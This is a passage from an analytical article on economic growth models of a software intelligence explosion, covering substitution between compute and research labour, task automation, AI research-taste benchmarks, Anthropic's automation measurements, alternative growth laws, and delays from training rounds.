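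It also mentions an extreme case in which AIs replace an experiment completely by working through a neural network's arithmetic in their own reasoning. With a fixed stock of computers, this would save no compute, because the AIs' reasoning runs on the same chips.

Forethought's best guess is a σ between 0.83 and 1, and it expects compute to matter little in the early stages of an explosion. That may be true of the pace of research, but limited compute affects acceleration more. Suppose σ is 0.83, the weights are equal, each experiment needs as much compute as before, and automation multiplies research labour by 900, as in Davidson and Houlden's scenario. Effort immediately rises tenfold, compared with 30-fold if σ were 1. But s drops from 0.5 to 0.2, so progress keeps accelerating only if r is above about 5. Almost any estimate of r would then imply one large jump followed by a slowdown.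 Forethought puts the chance of software alone raising effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year at only 10 to 40 percent.

### How well AI uses experiments

Until recently there was little direct evidence on whether better AI gets more out of a given amount of experimental compute. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight open-ended AI research problems, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. Jaffe and Sherburn gave the problems to 20 AI models and recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem.

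The model or expert described an experiment in words, and a separate AI coding agent, the same one every time, ran it on a single Nvidia H100 chip. The model or expert then studied the results and chose the next experiment. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours overall.

Jaffe and Sherburn compare how much chip time a model and the best expert need to reach the same score. A model that matches the expert's 40-hour result in 20 hours has a compute multiplier of 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

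In the growth equation, a higher multiplier works like a larger K, so these results give a rough value for θ. The multiplier has recently doubled for every 4.6 points that models gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, doubling the software level adds about 4.5 points. Dividing 4.5 by 4.6 gives a θ of about 1. At that value, experiments would hardly limit growth even if σ were low.

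That value is uncertain. The 95 percent interval for the recent trend runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling, which puts θ between 0.5 and 1.5. Before December 2025, a doubling took 15.7 points, which gives a θ of 0.3 and raises the r needed for steady doubling to about 3.5.

The problems were also easier to make progress on than much of the research at AI companies, because they fit on one chip and had quick, reliable scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, two models' multipliers fell by about half, though with so few problems this could be chance. Each attempt had only one chip, so a multiplier of 2 means finishing in half the time on the same hardware. The models might not do as well with half the hardware. The test also leaves out choosing which problems to work on.

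Reaching an expert's result sooner is also different from surpassing it. Leading models' final scores, relative to the expert's, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of recent acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the final solutions, and it found none with an essential component new to the literature. If future software progress needs such new components, the multiplier may rise more slowly.

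They also applied their trend to two existing forecasts. In the AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI progress, the trend raises the probability of a singularity driven only by better research judgement from 51 to 88 percent. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the trend could make acceleration self-sustaining once AI directs all experiments and no research money goes to people. If a third of the money still went to human researchers, acceleration would not sustain itself whenever experiments took more than about 30 percent of spending.

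None of these results is an estimate of σ. The main test changed the researcher's quality, while σ describes what happens when a company adds more labour of the same quality to the same experiments. Another of Jaffe and Sherburn's tests comes closer. They made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments until it had produced at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It used chip time 1.38 times as efficiently, at a 53 percent higher total cost, though the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is also consistent with no gain.

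AI models are also learning to predict the results of experiments without running them. On 1,173 past experiments, their accuracy was about halfway between that of always predicting that the score will match the previous one and the best that random variation allows.

Thinking can therefore probably replace some experiments. But σ depends on how quickly thinking becomes a worse substitute as it grows more abundant relative to experiments. Measuring that would require varying thinking and chip time separately, over a much wider range than one model's reasoning settings cover.

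## When AI can do only some research tasks

Even with experiments added, the basic model represents research labour as a single number, so in the model enough first-year students could outdo a leading researcher.

Tadepalli replaces the single number with a list of tasks. A weak system cannot do some of these tasks at all, no matter how many copies of it are running. A laboratory has L human researchers, who can work on any task, and a stock of compute C, which includes only the computers that run automated researchers. Human and AI labour add up on the tasks that AI can do, as in the basic model, while only people contribute to the rest.

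Better software now helps in two ways. It raises efficiency, the research that one unit of compute supplies on tasks AI can already do:

ν(A) = cA^η

It also raises capability, the share of tasks that AI can do:

α(A) = 1 − A^(−μ)

The share of research tasks that only people can do is A^(−μ), where A is the software level. A 1 percent rise in A shrinks this share by about μ (mu) percent, though it never reaches zero. If μ is ½, making the software four times better halves the share.

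Under these definitions, which differ from everyday usage, an AI system that starts writing better code at the same cost has become more efficient but not more capable, because it could already write code. So within each task, one brilliant performer is still equivalent to some number of adequate ones. Tadepalli admits this, but finds it easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole.

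### Two ceilings on research effort

The tasks complement one another, so extra work on one makes up only poorly for missing work on another. The elasticity of substitution σ, which lies between 0 and 1, now measures how poorly. If the laboratory divides its people and computers among the tasks as well as it can, research effort is

E = [α^(1/σ) X^ρ + (1−α)^(1/σ) L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

where X = cCA^η is the total AI labour, measured in human researchers. At σ = ½ this becomes

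E = 1 / [α²/X + (1−α)²/L]

and research behaves like a project whose steps follow one another. The total time is the sum of the times for the steps, so the slow ones dominate. The next table uses this formula for a laboratory with 100 human researchers.

| Share of tasks AI can do | X = 900 | X = 9,000 | X = 90,000 | Unlimited X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 360 | 396 | 400 | 400 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 5,263 | 9,174 | 10,000 |
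| 99% | 1,000 | 9,100 | 84,100 | 1,000,000 |

With half the tasks automated, even unlimited AI labour only quadruples research effort. The automated half takes no time, and all 100 people can work on the other half. This doubles the staff on each remaining task, so that half gets done twice as fast and the research takes a quarter of the time it did before.

In the column for 900 units of AI labour, raising the automated share from 90 to 99 percent adds nothing to research effort. The same AI labour would have to cover more tasks, and beyond 90 percent each of those tasks would get less labour than each task left to humans. Some people therefore go back to tasks that AI can do. The formula no longer applies at that point, and research effort is just the sum of the two workforces.

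Research effort therefore has two ceilings, and Tadepalli proves that it can never exceed either:

total labour: L + X

human bottleneck: L / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

### Why the smaller return governs growth

Better software raises both ceilings. In the long run total labour grows as A^η, and the human bottleneck rises as A^(μ/(1−σ)). Research effort follows whichever rises more slowly. If that is AI labour, the research equation becomes

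growth rate of A ≈ δ(cC)^λ A^(λη−β)

and if it is the human bottleneck,

growth rate of A ≈ δL^λ A^(λμ/(1−σ)−β)

Growth speeds up if the exponent on A is positive. Each case has its own version of r:

efficiency returns: r_E = λη/β

capability returns: r_C = λμ/((1−σ)β)

An explosion needs both to be above 1, since the smaller one determines what happens in the long run. In this model, sustained acceleration and a finite-time singularity occur under exactly the same condition.

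If r_E alone is above 1, AI keeps getting better at the tasks it can do, but the set of tasks it can't do barely shrinks. People then spend their time on those remaining tasks, which increasingly limit the pace of research as a whole. Economists call this the Baumol effect, in which the activities that improve most slowly come to dominate an economy's costs.

If r_C alone is above 1, AI learns new tasks quickly but has too little labour to do them. Rising efficiency increases the number of researchers, as population growth does in Jones's model. If efficiency rises too slowly, automation spreads a nearly fixed workforce over more tasks while ideas keep getting harder to find.

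An explosion does not require full automation, but the share of research tasks that only humans can do has to shrink fast enough. With σ at 0.61, Tadepalli's baseline, AI has to take over about 24 percent of the remaining human-only tasks each time research effort doubles. With σ at 0, it has to take over half of them. People always do some of the research in this model, whereas other models, such as Eth and Davidson's, begin after AI has taken over all of it.

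This is also why a σ below 1 limits growth less here than in the model with experiments. In that model, the fixed input keeps the same weight in the formula, so it eventually stops growth. Here, the weight on human labour falls as AI learns to do more tasks.

The long run may be far away, though, and growth can speed up greatly before it stalls. Suppose λ and β are both 1, σ is ½, r_E is 0.8 and r_C is 2. At the start AI can do none of the tasks, but it could supply ten times the human labour on any task it learned to do. As it learns, the growth rate more than quadruples over the first four doublings of the software level. Then AI labour becomes scarce and growth slows permanently, but it stays above its starting rate until the software is 100,000 times better.

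### Who sets the pace of steady doubling

Software doubles at a steady rate in the long run if the smaller of the two returns is exactly 1 and the larger is anything above 1. This is still a knife-edge condition, but it applies only to the smaller return.

How fast the software doubles depends on which return is the smaller. Tadepalli's bounds limit the growth rate to δ(L+cC)^λ when r_E is 1 and to δL^λ when r_C is 1. The proofs also give the exact long-run rates:

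- If r_E = 1 and r_C is larger, the growth rate settles at δ(cC)^λ, with a doubling time of ln 2 / (δ(cC)^λ).
- If r_C = 1 and r_E is larger, it settles at δL^λ, with a doubling time of ln 2 / (δL^λ).

When efficiency is the limit, the compute stock determines the rate of progress, as in the basic model, and the human researchers eventually stop mattering. When capability is the limit, the rate depends on the number of human researchers, and extra hardware does not raise it in the long run. If both returns equal 1, the rate depends on both people and compute.

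The table shows growth rates in an invented example with λ = β = 1 and σ = ½. The original laboratory's starting rate is 1, and its computers can initially do as much work as its people on any task that AI has learned.

| Limiting side | Resources | A = 1 | A = 10 | A = 100 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency (r_E = 1, r_C = 2) | original | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.01 | 1 |
| | twice the compute | 1.00 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
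| | twice the people | 2.00 | 1.20 | 1.02 | 1 |
| Capability (r_E = 2, r_C = 1) | original | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1 |
| | twice the compute | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1 |
| | twice the people | 2.00 | 1.83 | 1.97 | 2 |

Doubling the staff helps immediately in both cases, because people do all the work at the start. The benefit lasts only if progress is limited by the tasks that only humans can do. Doubling the compute does nothing until AI has learned some tasks. After that, it nearly doubles the pace in the efficiency case and hardly changes it in the capability case.

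A fixed team would also achieve the rate δL^λ in Romer's model, where ideas never get harder to find. Here ideas do get harder to find, but the same people concentrate on a shrinking set of tasks, and the two effects cancel.

Neither L nor C appears in r_E or r_C. Buying computers or hiring people can therefore change the pace of growth and how long a temporary acceleration lasts, but not whether growth eventually stalls, holds steady or explodes.

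### From task lengths to an automation rate

Tadepalli estimates the two returns in the same way as other researchers estimate r, by dividing growth rates, so the arbitrary units of the software level cancel:

r_E = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

r_C = rate at which the human-only share shrinks / [(1−σ) × growth of research effort]

The share of AI research tasks that only humans can do is hard to estimate, because no public list shows every task and whether AI can do it. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate how fast this share shrinks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

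Turning horizons into an automation rate requires assuming that every research task has a length, and that a model can do all tasks shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. It also requires weighting tasks by the working hours they take, and assuming that the lengths of long tasks follow a Pareto tail, a power law in which the share of working hours in tasks longer than T falls by a factor of 2^k each time T doubles. If k is 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human-only work, however long the horizon already is.

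The calibration needs six inputs. The growth rates are continuous yearly rates, so 0.69 means doubling every year.

| Input | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency | 0.92 (2.5-fold a year) | 0.42 to 2.02 |
| Growth of research labour | 0.86 (2.4-fold a year) | 0.64 to 1.15 |
| Growth of the time horizon | 1.93 (6.9-fold a year) | 1.57 to 2.36 |
| Share of horizon growth due to software | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 |
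| Tail index, k | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 |
| Elasticity between tasks, σ | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 |

The labour figure comes from staff numbers at leading AI companies since late 2022, and the horizon figure comes from METR's finding that horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Only the part of horizon growth due to software counts, because a software intelligence explosion has to happen without more training compute. The value of σ comes from a model of how AI affects the economy, because nobody has estimated it for research tasks.

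Efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. For capability, 46 percent of the horizon's growth rate is 0.89 a year. Multiplying this by k gives 1.16, so software alone shrinks the human-only share by about 69 percent a year. Dividing 1.16 by (1 − 0.61) × 0.86 gives an r_C of about 3.45.

Both central estimates are above 1, but the 95 percent intervals are wide: 0.45 to 2.52 for r_E and 0.60 to 8.22 for r_C.

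### Why 49 percent is not a forecast

To see how these uncertainties combine, Tadepalli drew the six inputs at random 200,000 times.

| Outcome | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 (explosion) | 49% |
| Only capability returns above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency returns above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

The 49 percent is the share of draws that meet the condition, and Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion. The draws come from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, not from anyone's considered beliefs about each input. They also describe past AI development, and the calculation assumes the model is correct, though it leaves out several things that could prevent an explosion.

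The share should be near one half when the central estimate of the limiting quantity is close to 1 and its range is wide. A small change in that estimate changes the share a lot. At the baseline, lowering efficiency returns by about 6 percent would rule out an explosion in the model.

Some growth that counts as an "explosion" is also very slow. If r_E = 1.07 and λ = 1, AI labour is the limit, and efficiency starts by doubling every nine months, then each doubling takes about 4 percent less time than the last. The singularity is then about 17 years away, compared with 19 months under Chan and colleagues' values. The first several doublings would look like steady doubling.

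The ranking of the two returns is a more robust result, because it does not depend on whether either is above or below 1. Efficiency returns are smaller in 80 percent of draws. If that is right, the steady case would be the one in which compute determines the rate of progress.

Learning the true growth rate of efficiency would remove, on average, 45 percent of the variance in whether a draw explodes. Learning the other five inputs together would remove 24 percent. The remaining 31 percent arises because the effect of one input depends on the value of another. None of the draws in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth explode, compared with 85 percent in the fastest fifth.

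Tadepalli's 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates that differ widely. The estimate that comes closest to measuring the right quantity is 1.17, and Tadepalli gives it half the weight. It tracks the falling price of running open models at a fixed score on a science test, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Tadepalli splits the other half equally among three estimates from studies of training: 0.99 for language models, 0.92 for computer vision and 0.09 for the part of language-model progress that helps at every scale.

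Used alone, with the same growth of labour, each of these would give a different r_E: 1.36, 1.15, 1.07 and 0.10 respectively. Efficiency returns would be above 1 in roughly three-quarters of draws with the first, and in almost none with the last. The choice of weights therefore matters as much as any part of the theory.

The denominator, growth in research effort, is also open to dispute. Counting experiment compute as part of that effort raises its growth to 1.15, which lowers the baseline r_E to 0.80. The data also cover different periods, with the labour data beginning in late 2022 and the price data covering only April 2024 to November 2025.

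### Are task lengths a good guide?

The Pareto tail is based on very little data. METR's test suite has 96 suitable tasks with measured human times, of which only 15 take longer than four hours. The longest takes 18.5 hours. The suite also has 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more, but people have timed only five of them. The tail for projects lasting weeks or months is therefore an extrapolation.

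Fitting the tail from one hour upwards instead of four hours lowers k from 1.31 to 0.52. Either this change or setting σ to 0 cuts capability returns, r_C, to about 1.4, and making both changes cuts them to about 0.5. So r_C stays above 1 with any one pessimistic input, but not with the most pessimistic values of k and σ together.

The tasks are also not a sample of AI research. METR built them to test AI systems, with automatic scoring, a clear scope and little outside context. Their lengths depend partly on which tasks were practical to build and to pay people to attempt.

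Measured horizons have also become less reliable. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR could say only that the later Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, near the top of what METR's tasks can measure.

The ratios also assume constant growth, but the trend has not been constant. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 40 percent acceleration in time horizons to October 2024. This acceleration matters less for the capability side than the tail does. With the slower trend for 2019 to 2025, a doubling every 196 days, r_C would still be about 2.3.

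Whether AI can do a task depends on more than how long the task takes people. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people finish in hours or days. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on work that Epoch AI's staff regularly do, such as planning research projects and graphic design. The two best models scored 65 percent on average. If the tasks that are hard to automate are the ones that need context or judgement, AI may still be unable to do many of them even with a longer time horizon.

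The model also treats each task as either human-only or fully open to AI, but much current use lies in between. According to The Indian Express, METR's investigation of Anthropic found that people still control the research and that most of the speed-up comes from AI assisting them. Staff using the company's strongest internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, far more than the 1.9-fold acceleration in its models' scores. Bottleneck tasks could explain part of that gap, as could duplicated effort, overestimates by staff, and the difference in timing, since the strongest models are recent and the 1.9 figure covers a whole year.

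Assuming constant elasticities is also a simplification. Efficiency cannot rise forever, for the same reasons that r falls in Davidson and Houlden's work, and AI may never take over some tasks. If AI never learned the last 1 percent of tasks, research effort could rise at most 100-fold with σ at 0, but about 130,000-fold with σ at 0.61. With σ at 0.61, software would probably come close to its physical limits before the tasks left to humans slowed progress much.

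The model also leaves out experiments and training runs, which would presumably add a third condition. But it may understate the effect of AI that chooses research directions better than any person, because it counts such judgement only as higher efficiency at that one task. In some forecasts, such judgement is the main driver of an explosion.

### How much research AI leads at Anthropic

Counting automated tasks directly would avoid the need for time horizons. Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright did this in September 2026 for Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Tadepalli, they divided the company's model research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted each kind by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. Tadepalli could not use the ratings because Anthropic published only the totals.

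Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the scale runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level called "collaborates", AI does large pieces of work under close direction. At "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The 26 percent that Chan and colleagues cite for August 2026 is the share at "leads", up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at "collaborates" or higher, but no measured area was fully autonomous.

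The potential gain in research effort depends heavily on how many tasks count as automated. If AI can do 26 percent of tasks and σ is 0.61, unlimited AI labour could raise research effort only 2.2-fold. If AI can do 90 percent, the increase could be about 370-fold.

The lower figure is close to what the time-horizon method gives for a four-hour horizon. Tasks of up to four hours make up 26 percent of all working hours in METR's suite, so a model with that horizon would automate 26 percent of the work. But Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and a 16-hour horizon should mean about 88 percent. Either the horizons overstate what AI can do in practice, or "leads" is a stricter standard than the growth model requires for counting a task as automated.

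If "leads" is the standard, the human-only share in the index fell from about 99 to 74 percent in six months, a continuous rate of 0.58 a year. Tadepalli's baseline is 2.5 a year, including the part due to growing compute. Replacing 2.5 with 0.58 and keeping the rest of the calibration gives capability returns of about 0.8, too low for an explosion.

That number is weak evidence because it comes from two dates at one company, when the share of work led by AI was rising quickly from almost nothing. Tadepalli's constant rate applies only to horizons above four hours, and by this standard Anthropic would have only just reached that range. The next figures will be a better test. At the baseline rate, with compute growing as before, Claude would lead about 79 percent of the work by February 2027. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the company acknowledges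 that companies have no standard method for such measurements and that AI may end up judging work that AI produced.

Supervising AI may be the human-only task that lasts longest. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked, and human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Unlike the human-only tasks in Tadepalli's model, this reading grows with the amount of AI labour, so faster or cheaper agents make the bottleneck worse.

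Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents for them. Raj reports that Anthropic's automatic systems flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review and pass about 50 of the most serious cases to people. The human-only share therefore depends partly on how much a company decides people should check. A company could shrink that share, and speed up its research, by having people check less.

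## Other growth laws, and the time each round of improvement takes

Most of the models so far multiply together fixed powers of the software level. This assumption partly determines their results, because under a power law, growth that keeps speeding up must reach infinity at a finite date. Under other growth laws, growth can speed up forever while the software level stays finite at every date. The models also treat improvement as continuous, although a new AI system can take months to build.

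The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff made an early calculation of this kind in 1985, when he considered what would happen if AI took over the work of keeping Moore's law going. In Ord's retelling, computers double in speed after two years. The AI researchers running on them then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and so on, until speed becomes infinite at the end of year four.

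Solomonoff's actual equations are more complicated. According to Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity*, they describe a community of human and artificial computer scientists. A yearly budget buys computing power that enlarges the community, and a larger community lowers the price of computing faster. If the budget initially adds the equivalent of the whole original community each year, the singularity comes after roughly 4½ years. With a tenth of the budget it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21½. As with hardware in the basic model, the size of the budget affects when the singularity comes but not whether it does.

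Neither version allows for ideas getting harder to find. If each doubling of speed took twice as much research as the last, Solomonoff's researchers would double speed at a steady rate, once every two years.

### Which stock is doubling?

The roboticist Hans Moravec separated two stocks that are easy to confuse. In Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, W is the world's knowledge and V is the speed of its computers. Each addition to knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor:

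V = exp(W)

Suppose a constant number of people add to knowledge, W, at a constant rate, so that dW/dt = 1. Then W = t, and speed is V = e^t. Speed doubles steadily, as in Moore's law, while each doubling of knowledge takes twice as long as the last. So β for the same research is 0 if the software level means V and 1 if it means W.

If the computers themselves do the research, at a rate proportional to their speed, then dW/dt = V. Starting from V = 1, the solution is V = 1/(1 − t), which reaches infinity at time 1. Knowledge, W, also reaches infinity at time 1 but grows much more slowly before then. At time 0.99, V is 100 and W is only 4.6.

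So whether growth is steady depends on which stock we measure, but here both stocks have a singularity. Ord shows that if two measures can only grow without limit together, a singularity in one implies a singularity in the other.

One measure of ability can go to infinity on a finite date while another only reaches its maximum. Ord's example is the average time a system works before making a mistake, which becomes infinite when the system reaches 100 percent accuracy on those tasks. METR's time horizons have a similar problem, so an infinite horizon would not imply infinite ability.

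Moravec thought V = exp(W) was too optimistic because it treats discoveries as independent, so that a better sorting algorithm, processor design and circuit each multiply the benefit of the others. But new discoveries often make old ones obsolete, and searching through more knowledge takes more computing. The weaker assumptions V = exp(√W) and even V = W² still gave a singularity, and only V = W reduced growth to an exponential.

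This agrees with the basic model. If W is the software level, then β and λ are both 1, and steady doubling requires research per computer to rise in proportion to W. Moravec noticed that the singularity must first appear somewhere between V = W and V = W², but found the equations in that range too hard to solve.

### Speeding up forever without reaching infinity

Ord's way of dating a singularity, adding up the time that each small gain takes, works for any growth law of the form dA/dt = f(A). At level A, a gain of dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the date is

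t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level to infinity

If the integral is finite and f stays positive along the way, the level reaches infinity at the time the integral gives. If the integral is infinite, there is no singularity. For f(A) = A², starting from 1, the integral equals 1. For f(A) = A, it is infinite, as expected for steady doubling.

If f(A) = A log A, the growth rate is log A, which rises without limit as A grows, so A eventually outgrows any exponential. But the time taken to reach level A is the integral of 1/f(A), which equals log(log A) plus a constant. This also rises without limit, so A is finite at every date.

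The doubling times show why. If going from 2 to 4 takes one year, the next three doublings take 0.58, 0.42 and 0.32 years. The times keep shrinking, but so slowly that their sum grows without limit, unlike under a power law.

| Years | Steady doubling, f = kA | f = kA log A | f = kA² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | infinite |
| 3 | 16 | 256 | |
| 4 | 32 | 65,536 | |
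| 5 | 64 | 4.3 billion | |
| 10 | 2,048 | about 10³⁰⁸ | |

(The constant k differs between columns so that the first doubling always takes a year.)

The futurist Ray Kurzweil defended this form in a 2003 discussion with Moravec and the science fiction author Vernor Vinge, which Sandberg quotes. Kurzweil found it hard to justify knowledge growing at a rate equal to its size raised to a power above 1, but a logarithm seemed easier to justify. If a network's value to each user rises with the logarithm of its size, then its value to all n users rises as n log n. Ord independently reached the same form by assuming that each AI researcher's productivity rises in proportion to the logarithm of the number of researchers.

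Kurzweil also doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. That is a good reason to expect any singular law to fail eventually, but it is no reason to prefer A log A to, say, A^1.1 in the range where either could apply.

Kurzweil's own growth law from 2001 produces similar growth for a different reason. In it, knowledge and technology improve each other, which alone would give steady doubling, and the resources for computing also grow exponentially from causes outside the model. Sandberg asks why those resources would not respond to growing knowledge too. Any such feedback would bring back a singularity. If the stock of computers is fixed, the outside growth disappears and Kurzweil's law gives steady doubling.

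Ord concedes that A log A is a narrow target, because a little duplicated effort or growing difficulty would spoil it. But this can take a long time. Multiplying A log A by A^−0.05, for example, still leaves the growth rate rising until A reaches about 500 million, after which it falls towards zero.

Measurements over a limited range cannot settle whether a singularity lies ahead, because the integral depends on f at every level up to infinity. Suppose a measure of AI ability grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. Ord points out that if the growth rate keeps rising by ten points a month, ability grows as e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date. A power law fitted to the same three figures would predict a singularity.

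Cunningham and colleagues avoid the confusion by using "intelligence explosion" only for growth that reaches infinity in finite time. Acceleration can sustain itself without doing this. They also allow the strength of each feedback to change as AI improves, so acceleration today might be only temporary.

### Improvement in rounds

Ord's larger objection is that the models treat time as continuous. AI researchers have to find an improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work before it can help find the next improvement. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, by analogy with epidemics, where the term means the time between one infection and those it causes.

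Compare dA/dt = A² with a version in which the same rule applies once per round:

next level = A + A²

Starting from 1, the continuous version reaches infinity at time 1. The stepwise version gives 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. If each round takes one unit of time, the level at time 1 is only 2. At this pace the level still grows extremely fast, but it is finite at every date, because each round adds a finite amount and only finitely many rounds fit before any date.

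Shorter rounds bring the two versions closer together. If each round takes a tenth of a unit of time and adds a tenth of A², the level at time 1 is about 6. If each round takes a hundredth of a unit and adds a hundredth of A², the level is about 30. The level becomes infinite at time 1 only if infinitely many rounds take place before then.

Ord then lets the length of the rounds vary. If T_n is the length of round n, a singularity occurs exactly when two conditions hold:

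- the sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, so infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time; and
- the level A grows without limit over those rounds.

A singularity requires both conditions. If each round takes half as long as the last, the time condition holds, and adding 1 to the level in each round is then enough for a singularity. If the rounds instead take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, their total length has no limit, so no gain per round is large enough. A singularity is also impossible if rounds have any minimum length.

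### What steady doubling requires of each round

Ord also relates generation time to doubling time:

doubling time = generation time / doublings per round

Steady doubling requires the ratio of each round's length to the number of doublings in it to stay constant, but the length itself can change. A laboratory could go from six-month rounds with two doublings each to three-month rounds with one doubling each. Software would still double every three months, though someone who saw only the release dates would think progress had sped up.

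Putting rounds into the research equation shows when the ratio stays constant. Suppose every round takes a time T, and the automated researchers improve only when a new system replaces them at the end. Effort is then fixed within each round, at the level that the current system supplies. With E = CA, the level rises in one round by a factor of

[1 + βδC^λ A^(λ−β) T]^(1/β)

If r is 1, λ equals β and the factor no longer depends on A. Every round then brings the same number of doublings, and software doubles at a steady rate, as in continuous time. Each round brings fewer doublings than the last if r is below 1 and more if r is above 1, but even then there is no singularity.

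The next table applies this to Chan and colleagues' values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which lead to a singularity after 19 months. The last column keeps those values and the initial pace, but the researchers improve only once every three months.

| Months | Software level, continuous improvement | Software level, three-month rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 13 | 5.1 |
| 18 | about 1,900 | 18 |
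| 19 | infinite | |
| 24 | | 107 |
| 36 | | about 290,000 |

The delay has little effect in the first six months but a very large one by month 18. It also limits how much extra research effort can achieve later.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives that limit from an equation in which better AI speeds up research only after a delay τ. Translated into the basic model, the result is that if r is above 1, a small lead, measured in doublings of software, grows at a rate that approaches

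ln r / τ

as research effort becomes very large. More effort cannot push it beyond that without a shorter development cycle. If r is 1.2 and the delay is six months, the lead takes at least 1.9 years to double. If r is 2, it can double every six months.

### Training runs on fixed computers

Training new systems is the most obvious obstacle to short rounds, since the largest training runs take months. Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms could shorten them. If training became 30 times as efficient, for instance, a laboratory could make its runs a third as long and still give each new system ten times as much effective training. If each run is shorter than the last, run times could approach zero, so retraining would delay an explosion but not prevent it.

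They also point out that the length of a training run is partly a choice. A company whose systems become outdated within weeks has good reason to train them faster. Improvements that developers make after the main training run avoid most of the delay, but Ord doubts that they could sustain an explosion alone. An AI system can redesign the software around itself in seconds, but will probably soon run out of useful changes if the underlying model stays the same.

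Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the delay from retraining in two ways. In the simpler calculation, software efficiency has to double about five times before research becomes twice as fast. To double the pace of the whole cycle, the company must also halve its training time, which takes one more doubling of efficiency. Needing six doublings instead of five makes the acceleration take about 20 percent longer. But if one doubling would otherwise have been enough, the company needs two, so retraining slows the most extreme explosions the most.

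At r = 1, software doubles at a steady rate even if the company leaves its training time unchanged, because there is no acceleration to keep up with.

The other calculation is a spreadsheet model that assumes a company suddenly automates research while its training runs are still long. Half of the compute goes to finding better algorithms and half to continually retraining the AI. The table shows how many months pass before software reaches infinity. The initial doubling time, with research labour held fixed, also differs by row, from half a month to 1.4 months.

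| Software doublings needed to double the pace of research | No retraining | First run of 30 days | First run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | – | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining now doubles or triples the time instead of adding 20 percent. According to Forethought, the simpler calculation gives a smaller delay because it assumes that companies have gradually shortened their training runs as research sped up. If full automation arrived suddenly, their training runs would still be designed for a slower pace of research.

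Both calculations assume that half as much computation takes half as much time, so neither sets a minimum length for a training run. Forethought warns that retraining could slow an explosion much more if a laboratory cannot spread training across enough chips.

The length of a training run is roughly the computation it needs divided by the computing power the company gives it. A company with a fixed stock of computers can shorten the run only by training more efficiently, training a less ambitious system, or taking computers away from its automated researchers and their experiments.

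Extra computers can run more researchers during each round, and they can also shorten the round. If they only run more researchers, the clock result of the basic model fails. The next table assumes that λ and β are both ½ and that software would double every month if improvement were continuous.

| Stock of computers | Doublings in three months, continuous improvement | Doublings in a fixed three-month round |
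|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 16 | 12 | 4.7 |
| 64 | 24 | 6.4 |

Growth is steady in every row. In the continuous model, each quadrupling of the hardware doubles the pace of growth, but with fixed rounds it adds at most two doublings per round. If doubling the hardware also halved the length of each round and λ were 1, each round would bring the same gain in half the time, and the clock result would hold again. The value of extra hardware therefore depends heavily on how much of each round a company can speed up by using more chips at once.

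### Work that has to happen in sequence

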